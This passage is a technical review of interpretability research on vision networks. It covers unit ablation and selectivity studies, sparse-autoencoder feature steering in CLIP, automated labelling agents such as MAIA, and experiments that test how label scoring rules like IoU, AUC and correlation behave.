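They also took the 20 units that best matched doors and forced them on at a chosen position, setting each to the level that it normally exceeds at only 1% of positions. This readily produced a door of a suitable size and style on a building, especially on top of an existing window, but almost never produced one on a tree or in the sky. They tried every position in 10,000 pictures, so the failures to produce a door are a regular pattern.

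The label "door" is therefore incomplete, since these units produce doors only where the surroundings suit a door. This is presumably because later layers combine the units' signals with those of other units.

These are the strongest results in favor of dissection labels, because the effects matched the labels. But they apply to groups of 20 units, and nearly half of the tree area remained. In a similar GAN for kitchens, a single unit labelled "window" predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, yet the GAN sometimes drew large windows while this unit was inactive. A generator also differs from a classifier because it has to draw every tree in the picture, while a classifier can ignore any object that doesn't help it choose a class.

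### Do selective units matter more?

Two years earlier, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had reported results that seem to contradict this. They studied class selectivity, which measures how strongly a unit favors one of the network's output classes:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average activation over all the other classes. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and a unit with the same average activation for every class scores 0.

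Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's overall performance fell. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no relation to the size of the drop (Spearman correlation 0.095). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, removing more selective units tended to cause smaller drops (−0.428). In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing others. They concluded that methods based on selective units or on activation maximization "may be misleading".

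Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by removing single units from AlexNet and ResNet-18 and measuring the damage to each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on the same 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

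Every class has the same number of test photographs, so the change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes in the 365 classes. Even a severe loss in one class almost disappears in that average:

| Unit removed | Class | Points lost in that class | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfalls | waterfall | 50 | 50 / 365 = 0.14 |
| Beds | youth hostel | 23 | 23 / 365 = 0.06 |
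| Beds | bedroom | 15 | 15 / 365 = 0.04 |

Small gains in other classes can also offset some of this loss. Removing a single unit from AlexNet's convolutional layers never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but for more than half of the units in the last of these layers, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

The largest loss among 365 classes will often be sizable by chance, so Zhou and colleagues compared removing units with removing random directions, which they obtained by rotating the layer's activations as in the earlier dissection experiment. The largest losses were smaller when they removed random directions. This supports their view that individual units specialize in a few classes.

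The two groups' results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, which can happen when a unit matters a lot to only a few classes. But removing these units did more damage to their worst-affected class. Removing units with a higher IoU for some concept also did more damage to their worst-affected class, though to a lesser extent.

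Averaging can't explain the whole disagreement. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a loss of 50 points in one class would lower overall accuracy by a noticeable 5 points. Yet Morcos and colleagues found the strongest negative correlation on CIFAR-10. They traced most of it to the early layers and found no relation in the later ones. Units in early layers tend to detect edges and colors that many classes share, so it makes sense that the least selective ones would be important there. Redundancy could hide the importance of selective units in later layers.

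The choice of network may matter too. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalization in their convolutional networks, which they found makes units less selective. Zhou and colleagues used a plain AlexNet for most of their analysis. When they added batch normalization, removing a unit did less damage to the class most affected.

Class selectivity is also a poor measure of a concept label's accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network might have one unit that responds to cars and another that responds to wheels. If the car unit averages 9 on cars and 1 on every other class, its selectivity is 0.80. If the wheel unit averages 9 on both cars and trucks and 1 on the rest, its selectivity is only 0.65, even though "wheel" may describe it perfectly. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their results may not apply to it.

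### Predicting which class will suffer

Zhou and colleagues also came close to testing whether the labels could predict the effects of removing a unit. They trained a simple classifier to predict which of the 365 scene classes would lose the most accuracy when a given unit was removed. The classifier's only information about the unit was the unit's IoU with each dissection concept. They trained it on units from three copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights, then tested it on units from the last convolutional layer of two more copies.

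The predictions were right for 38.67% of units. Random guessing would be right for about 0.3%, so the concept scores contain a lot of information about what a unit does for the network. But class selectivity did about as well, at 38.08%, a difference of three units out of 512 across the two test networks.

Some of the other 61% of units may still have correct labels. If the prediction for a bed unit is "bedroom" and the class harmed most is "youth hostel", the prediction counts as a miss, although either result fits the label. The classifier also used a unit's scores for all the concepts, whereas someone reading a dissection label sees only the highest-scoring concept.

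### Training networks to be less selective

Both groups removed units from networks that had already been trained. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that this can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units at all. It shows only what happens when a network loses a unit that the rest of its weights were trained to expect. They therefore changed the training, adding a term to the quantity that it minimizes:

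loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity)

With α at zero, this is ordinary training. A negative α penalizes class selectivity and a positive α rewards it. For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the results were:

| α | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as with α = 0 |

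The network became slightly more accurate with less selectivity, and it lost no accuracy even at a third of the usual level. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about two percentage points of accuracy at a twentieth of the normal level. Rewarding selectivity in ResNet-18 lowered accuracy at every reward strength tested, down to about 25% at the strongest.

A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading selectivity over combinations of units, which the index doesn't measure. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective, so the penalty had not just moved selectivity from single units to combinations.

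This is good evidence that an image classifier doesn't need highly class-selective units, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of the ones it has. The AlexNet that lost 50 percentage points on waterfalls did depend on its waterfall unit, even if different training could have produced a network without one. The penalty also applies only to class selectivity, not selectivity for concepts, so a network could become less class-selective while keeping units for wheels or snow that are useful for many classes.

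*Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, also from 2020, suggests more broadly that class selectivity in single neurons may mislead researchers trying to understand how networks work. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity does matter for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data). A trained network might therefore contain selective units that were more useful early in training than they are now.

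### Steering features in vision transformers

Recent experiments mostly intervene on features, the outputs of sparse autoencoders, instead of on the original units. Each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations. Researchers can steer the network by adding more of that direction, then see how the output changes.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) forced one feature at a time to a very high activation in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They then measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a list of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is about 1/*n* if steering moves all the probability onto *n* words in equal shares. Of 12,000 features, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than ten words. About 100 features (0.8%) moved all the probability to a single word, such as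 "dragon".

The score measures how concentrated a feature's effect is, without comparing that effect with any label, so the 11% is not the share of features that do what their label predicts. Joseph and colleagues note that a feature promoting "carrot" and "organization" equally would still score well. A low score also doesn't show that a feature is meaningless. One feature spread its effect over words such as "sand", "desert" and "beach", probably because the list had no single word for what it represents. Other features may score low because they only have an effect together with others, or because the forced activations are too extreme.

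They also compared features with the layer's original units, using a quarter of each. Steering features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, and steering units gave access to about 50. But similar proportions of each were steerable, and the autoencoder has 64 times as many features as the layer has units, so the advantage comes from having more features.

Another experiment in the same paper tested both claims in sequence. Joseph and colleagues first found features that were more active on images with a certain property, then removed them to see whether CLIP stopped relying on that property. One such property was written text, since writing "tiger" across a photograph of something else can make CLIP answer "tiger". They removed 495 of 49,152 features that responded to such writing, or close relatives of those features:

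| Set of photographs with misleading text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 66% | 72% |
| PAINT | 63% | 67% |
| Materzyńska and colleagues' set | 54% | 79% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 percentage points, so the effect of removing these features was fairly specific to text. As a group, the features behaved as expected from the images that activate them.

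The results were weaker for hair color. Removing features for blond hair was meant to help CLIP tell men from women when hair color is misleading. In the best of twelve layers, it raised accuracy from 77.78% to 81.11% on the combination of gender and hair color on which CLIP was least accurate, while removing random features changed almost nothing. The reported accuracies suggest that this group contained 180 photographs, so the gain would be six photographs. When the researchers allowed accuracy on other groups to fall by up to 4%, accuracy on this group reached 86.67%.

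In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), human annotators described about 6,600 features across all layers of three vision transformers. The researchers then traced which features contributed most to an answer and looked for ones that shouldn't matter. For the class "freight car", for instance, one of the main contributors was a feature for graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet.

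The researchers removed one such feature for each of seven classes. If the descriptions were right, the network should have become better at telling real members of a class from photographs with only the misleading cue, such as graffiti without a freight car. Its score on this task, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ordinary accuracy barely changed (84.9% to 84.8%). A method that analyzes the whole training set of each class reached 0.917, so removing one feature per class achieved about four fifths of that improvement. This result supports the descriptions, but it covers only seven features, which the researchers had picked for their importance.

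Nobody seems to have predicted an effect from each label in a large set of labelled features and counted how often the predictions came true. The 6,600 descriptions could be used for such a count. The closest figure is the 39% from AlexNet, which measures something slightly different.

### Using interventions to write better labels

Vision transformers also make the first claim harder to check. Each image patch can take in information from every other patch, so a feature may be most active on a patch that doesn't contain what caused it to fire. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature for "despair" that was most active on a patch of background, although spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture caused it to fire. They inspected 100 features in each layer by hand and found this kind of mismatch in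 about 14% of those in one late layer. Network dissection would tend to mislabel such features because it relies on the active region.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* labels features without using active regions. It gives a blank white image to a model that combines a vision transformer with a language model, adds one feature to the transformer's activations and prompts the language model to describe the image. The resulting label describes the feature's effect on the later parts of the model, so it is closer to the second claim, whereas a label based on top-activating images is closer to the first.

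The researchers compared labels for the 300 features on which the two methods' IoU scores differed most. In 125 cases, the label from photographs with the active regions highlighted named an animal, while steering gave a description of a background. For one feature, the photographs led to "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", and steering led to a description of thin branches with berries. When everything except the active regions was hidden, only about 20 labels mistakenly named an animal. Because these features had the largest disagreements, the figures don't show how common the mistake is overall.

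Steering alone did not give better labels on average. For Gemma 3, one of the models, images generated from a steering label excited the feature more than a random photograph did in 67.5% of cases, compared with 79.1% for labels from photographs with highlighted regions and 83.8% for labels that used both sources. Labels from photographs also tended to score higher when the steering label agreed with them, so agreement between the two methods is a useful sign that a label is right.

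Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, make the effect of a feature visible. They raise or lower the feature's activation and use a decoder to turn the altered activations back into an image, so a viewer can see, for example, a bird's stripes become denser. To test whether this helps, they asked GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, which of two held-out photographs activates a feature more. The photographs in each pair looked alike to the network overall but differed strongly in that feature. These are the results for 1,000 features of DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, on three of the four datasets:

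| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written label | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| The same, plus reconstructions | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus reconstructions | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The reconstructions helped a little on birds and cars, but not on ImageNet. Adding weakly activating photographs helped considerably more and requires no intervention. The same model wrote the labels after seeing the strongly activating photographs. On birds and cars, these labels led to the right choice in only about 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

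## Tests on generated images and checks of the scoring rules

Testing a label on photographs requires knowing which photographs show the concept. Broden's annotations cover only a fixed list of concepts, but newer labelling methods can produce almost any phrase, and no dataset marks every photograph that shows, for example, "fluffy animal tails". Text-to-image models can avoid this problem by generating images of the concept.

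### Turning a label into pictures

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, made this idea into a standard test:

1. Put the label into a prompt, such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label, and generate 50 pictures.
2. Record the unit's activation on each picture and on a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. Compare the two sets of activations.

They use two scores for the comparison. If *a* stands for the activations on *n* control photographs and *b* for those on *m* generated pictures, then

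AUC = (number of pairs with *a* < *b*) / (*n* × *m*)

MAD = (mean of *b* − mean of *a*) / (standard deviation of *a*)

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random control photograph does. It is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for a useless label. MAD (mean activation difference) also reflects how much stronger the response to generated pictures is. In an invented example with control activations of 1, 2 and 6 and generated ones of 4 and 9, the generated activation is higher in five of the six pairs, so AUC is 0.83. The means are 3 and 6.5, and the standard deviation of the control activations is 2.65, so MAD is (6.5 − 3)/2.65, or 1.3.

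A good test should give high scores to correct labels and low scores to random ones. Kopf and colleagues checked this on 50 class scores in each of four networks, where the class name is the correct label:

| Network | AUC, correct label | AUC, random label | MAD, correct label | MAD, random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
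| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

The result is a clear pass, but the test is easy because a random class name is usually very wrong, whereas a bad label for a unit in the middle of a network is more often slightly wrong.

Ordinary networks process optimized visualizations very differently from photographs, and the same could be true of generated pictures, which are also synthetic. Kopf and colleagues therefore compared how strongly class scores activate on generated pictures and on photographs of the same class. The activations overlapped heavily and were only slightly higher on the generated pictures. This is reassuring for class scores, but it doesn't show that units in the middle of a network respond so similarly. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* labels units more cautiously, using crops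 from top-activating photographs because synthetic examples often fall outside the training distribution. It averages the crops' CLIP representations and picks the closest concept from a list, or leaves the unit unlabelled if no concept is close enough.

Kopf and colleagues then compared three labelling methods on 50 random units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. INVERT, the one method new here, chooses the dataset class that a unit's activations best separate from everything else. These are the average AUC scores:

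| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, scenes | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, scenes | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN's labels did little better than random ones, and no better for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. INVERT has an advantage on AUC because it uses AUC to choose its labels. CLIP-Dissect scored better than INVERT on MAD for every convolutional network. All the methods also tended to score lower in the earlier layers of a ResNet-18.

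Part of MILAN's poor result may come from the image generator. MILAN often produces descriptions like "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing", which a text-to-image model can hardly depict. Kopf and colleagues reply that people ought to be able to understand an explanation. That is a fair objection to "nothing", but "white areas" could describe a unit exactly and still score low.

### Agents that design their own tests

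CoSy tests a label after it has been written. A researcher who suspects that a unit responds to bow ties would instead try a bow tie on a dog, then one on a child, and revise the guess after each result. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) automates this process with a system called MAIA, which gives a set of tools to GPT-4V, a model that handles text and images. MAIA writes short programs that combine these tools. They can retrieve the 15 photographs that most activate a unit, generate new pictures, edit existing ones (adding antelope horns to a horse, for instance) and measure the unit's response to the results. MAIA ends with a description and a label for the unit.

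Rott Shaham and colleagues devised a test that uses generated images to compare MAIA's labels with MILAN's and with those of human experts who used the same tools as MAIA. For each label, a language model writes seven prompts for pictures that should excite the unit and seven for neutral pictures. The three labels for each unit yield 42 prompts in total. From these, a second language model picks the seven that best fit each label and the seven that fit it least. An image generator draws the pictures, and comparing the unit's average activations on the two groups shows how well the label predicts its behavior.

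The common pool can reveal incomplete labels. Suppose a unit responds to trains and dogs, and one method labels it "trains". If another method detected the response to dogs, the pool contains dog prompts, and the second language model may pick them for the neutral pictures for "trains". The unit then responds strongly to pictures that should barely activate it. But if no method detected the response to dogs, the pool contains no dog prompts and the test can't reveal the omission.

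MAIA's labels predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three networks tested, and often about as well as the experts' labels. Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial units with known correct labels by connecting an object detector to a chosen phrase. Some units responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only in the presence of another, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges chose which of two labels was closer to the correct one. They preferred MAIA's to MILAN's in 73% of trials, the experts' to MILAN's in 83%, and MAIA's to the experts' in 53%. This is good evidence that experiments lead to better labels than a single look at the top-activating images. The artificial units are probably tidier than real ones, though, because each was built from an object detector.

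The agent needs supervision. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that it is prone to confirmation bias and draws conclusions from small samples. Its tools also sometimes fail, for example by removing the wrong object or drawing a flag on a flagpole that should have none. Small samples may be hard to avoid because every picture takes time to make. *AnyBottle* (2026), which still uses a MAIA agent to label units, instructs it to prefer experiments of one to three prompts or edits and to conclude after 25 rounds.

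A successor called SAIA, described by Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, addresses the confirmation bias by testing its own conclusion before it stops. In one example, SAIA concluded that a model recognized teddy bears better in educational settings. A separate language model wrote prompts for teddy bears inside and outside such settings, but the scores on the resulting pictures didn't differ as predicted. Pictures of children playing with the bear scored highest, so SAIA revised its hypothesis. Most runs end after two to four such rounds.

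SAIA's comparison is stricter than one against unrelated control photographs, because both sets of pictures contain the teddy bear and differ only in the suspected attribute. Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models they had built to depend on known attributes, and report that its conclusions improved with these extra rounds. These experiments concern a whole model's score for an object, not a unit inside the network, but the same comparison would work for a unit.

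In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) consider MAIA and OpenMAIA, a 2025 version based on open-source models, needlessly complex. Their method replaces the agent with a fixed loop. A small language model proposes a label, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures is the label's score. After ten rounds and an attempt to summarize the best candidates, the method picks the highest-scoring label. For one unit, the loop started from class names such as "pool table" and arrived at "weightlifting". LINE's labels reached an average AUC of 0.95 on the CoSy test, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT.

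LINE searches for labels whose generated images activate the unit, and CoSy then grades those labels by the same criterion. To check whether this overlap favors LINE, Zaigrajew and colleagues had LINE use a different image generator from the one in the test. LINE's scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

### The "pet" unit

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested the scoring rules. They first showed that most ways of grading a label, including human ratings, IoU and the CoSy scores, compare the unit's activation on each image with whether that image shows the concept.

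Their example is a unit that is active for pets. The probing dataset has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three. Two of the simplest scoring rules are

recall = (active images that show the concept) / (all active images)

precision = (active images that show the concept) / (all images that show the concept)

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so the unit's activity is the ground truth. This swaps precision and recall relative to the usual convention, which treats the unit as a detector and defines recall as the fraction of the dogs it finds. They acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary, and it does not affect IoU.

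| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because every image that activates the unit shows an animal, and "dog" has perfect precision because every dog activates the unit. Of the three measures, only IoU scores "pet" higher than both of these labels.

The gap can be much wider for real units. If only the top 60 images of Gale and colleagues' butterfly unit count as active, the label "Monarch" has a recall of 98% and a precision of 5%.

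### Removing and adding marks

The same idea leads to two tests that any scoring rule should pass. Start with a unit and its correct label, and write *c* for the list that has a 1 for each image showing the concept and a 0 for each of the others. The missing-labels test makes the concept too narrow by erasing about half of the 1s at random:

*c*⁻ᵢ = *c*ᵢ with probability 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The extra-labels test makes the concept too broad. It keeps every 1 and turns some of the 0s into 1s, each with probability

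|*c*| / (*n* − |*c*|)

where *n* is the number of images and |*c*| the number that show the concept. This doubles the number of 1s on average. Each test then computes the average change in the score *s*, where *a* is the list of activations:

Δ*s* = average of *s*(*a*, *c*±) − *s*(*a*, *c*)

Both altered lists describe the unit worse than the correct one, so the score should fall. A rule's scores run from 0 to 1, and the rule passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of units in both tests.

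It is easy to work out what happens to an ideal unit. Suppose that it outputs 1 on exactly the 100 images, out of 10,000, that show its concept, and 0 on all the others. Each of these rules gives the correct label a score of 1 and the altered lists the following scores:

| Rule | Half the marks erased | Marks doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| AUC, predicting activity from the concept | 0.75 | 0.995 |
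| AUC, predicting the concept from activations | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| MAD | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 |

(AUC comes in two versions because, like recall and precision, it depends on which list counts as the truth. CoSy uses the second version, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* calls inverse AUC. MAD here leaves out CoSy's division by the standard deviation.)

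Oikarinen, Yan and Weng ran both tests on ideal units and on real units from vision and language models. The figures for real units show how often each rule's score fell as it should:

| Rule | Missing-labels test | Extra-labels test | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 99.99% | No |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
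| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation here means Pearson correlation. Of the 18 rules tested, these five passed, two gave inconclusive results and eleven failed.

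Oikarinen, Yan and Weng stress that passing is a minimum requirement, since a rule can pass and still rank labels poorly. They therefore ran a second experiment on units with known functions, mostly class scores. They scored many pairings of units with labels and measured how consistently each rule ranked the correct pairings above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84) and IoU (0.81). Inverse AUC reached 0.76, MAD 0.70 and recall 0.67. Precision fails one of the tests but reached 0.80, close to IoU, so a rule that fails a test can still be useful.

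Oikarinen, Yan and Weng got essentially the same results when they repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories in place of random images. This addresses a possible objection that real labels don't go wrong by losing or gaining random images. A label that is too broad usually adds related things, such as bears for a pet unit.

### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

Most of the rules that fail would pass if concepts were common. For ideal units active on more than 10% of images, every rule except recall passes the extra-labels test. But an ImageNet class makes up only one image in a thousand, and sparse autoencoder features are active even more rarely.

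Suppose that the ideal unit's concept appears in 10 of the 10,000 images instead of 100. Doubling the marks adds 10 wrong ones, so the unit is inactive on half of the marked images, which should matter to anyone relying on the label. But AUC compares the active images with all 9,990 inactive ones, so the 10 wrong marks lower the score by only 0.0005, too little to count. Inverse AUC and MAD are similarly insensitive to missing marks, because they average over thousands of unmarked images, only five of which should have been marked.

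IoU ignores images that neither activate the unit nor show the concept, so it falls to 0.5 no matter how rare the concept is. Correlation uses those images, but it also depends on how much each list varies. For a rare concept, that variation depends mainly on the few images with a 1.

### Ratings that reward broad labels

The most common check is to ask people whether a label fits a unit's top-activating images, but this measures only recall. A rater who sees nine images of dogs and cats should accept "animal" as readily as "pet". Bau and colleagues' raters judged top-activating images, so their answers can't show how many of network dissection's labels were too broad.

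In the experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, participants choose between two query photographs, which is close to measuring AUC. A participant with only a vague idea of what a unit responds to will usually choose correctly, because a random weakly activating photograph rarely shows anything similar.

Adding random images to the top-activating ones doesn't solve the problem. Researchers who study language models often compute correlation on a sample that is half top-activating and half random. Correlation passes the extra-labels test when images are drawn uniformly, but it failed at 60% when Oikarinen, Yan and Weng used 25 top-activating and 25 random images. Strongly activating images dominate such a sample, so the score behaves much like recall.

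A fair rating study has to cover the whole activation range, which is expensive. Having three raters check all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs for one concept would cost about $600. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reduced this to $0.72 per label by using 90 photographs and two raters. They oversample strongly activating photographs that probably show the concept, then weight each photograph to correct for this. A photograph that was 20 times as likely to be sampled as in a uniform draw counts one twentieth as much.

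They used this method to compare five ways of labelling 100 units in each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer:

| Labelling method | Average correlation with the unit's activations |
|---|---|
| Linear explanations, limited to one concept | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.120 |

(Describe-and-Dissect has a language model summarize descriptions of strongly activating image crops. Linear explanations, the method of Oikarinen and Weng from 2024, normally combine several weighted concepts.)

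The winning method is the only one of the five designed to fit the entire activation range. MAIA runs experiments but did no better than much simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that it focuses on strong activations, which makes its labels too specific for weaker ones, and that the quality of its labels varies more from unit to unit. Even a correlation of 0.195 means that the label accounts for less than 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. The correlations are low partly because raters make mistakes (about 13% of the time in a pilot) and because a yes-or-no concept can't exactly match finely graded activations.

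### Generated pictures that reward narrow labels

Generated-image tests have the opposite bias, because they penalize labels that are too broad but not labels that are too narrow. Pictures made from the label "dog" all activate the pet unit, so "dog" scores as well as "pet". Pictures made from "animal" include bears and flamingos, which lower the score. The control photographs may well include cats, which also activate the unit strongly, but too few to noticeably lower the score for "dog". Consistent with this, Kopf and colleagues found that removing a class's photographs from the control set hardly changed the scores for the correct labels.

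Oikarinen, Yan and Weng describe this as a built-in version of the missing-labels test. Only the generated pictures count as showing the concept, so any control photograph that also shows it is wrongly counted as not showing it. Inverse AUC and MAD are sensible choices for such data because these errors barely affect them. For the same reason, neither can show that a label is too narrow.

LINE's results look like an example of this bias. Zaigrajew and colleagues also computed the correlation between each unit's activations and an image-text model's rating of how well the label fits each photograph. On both networks trained on scenes, Describe-and-Dissect had the highest correlation of the four methods compared, although LINE and CLIP-Dissect beat it on AUC. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute its low AUC scores to overly broad descriptions, such as "various perched creatures". A broad description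 may well fit a unit's moderate activations better than a narrow one does. (The correlations themselves were all below 0.1, and LINE led on both measures for the networks trained on ImageNet.)

The two biases can cancel out. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng suggest measuring precision on generated pictures and recall on top-activating photographs, then combining the two into an F1 score. For the pet unit, "animal" would score 0.67, "dog" 0.80 and "pet" 1. Another option is to have a model mark the concept in every image, generated or not, so that no marks are missing.

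Network dissection's scoring rule, IoU, passes both tests, so the choice of IoU alone can't explain weak dissection labels. But the tests cover only the formula, not the way dissection applies it. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng scored whole images and chose the activation threshold that worked best on a separate set of units, whereas dissection scores regions and fixes the threshold at the top 0.5% of activations. The tests also don't validate the 0.04 cut-off, since a rule can rank labels correctly and still give the best one a low score.

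The list of concepts also matters. Before the rating study, Oikarinen and colleagues scored more methods automatically, using an image-text model instead of the raters. On ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.12 for dissection's labels, 0.14 for Mu and Andreas's formulas and 0.24 for single-concept linear explanations. They think the likely reason is that Broden lacks the animal species and other specific categories that late units in an ImageNet classifier respond to. They expect dissection to do better on earlier layers or on networks trained on scenes, where Broden's concepts fit more closely.
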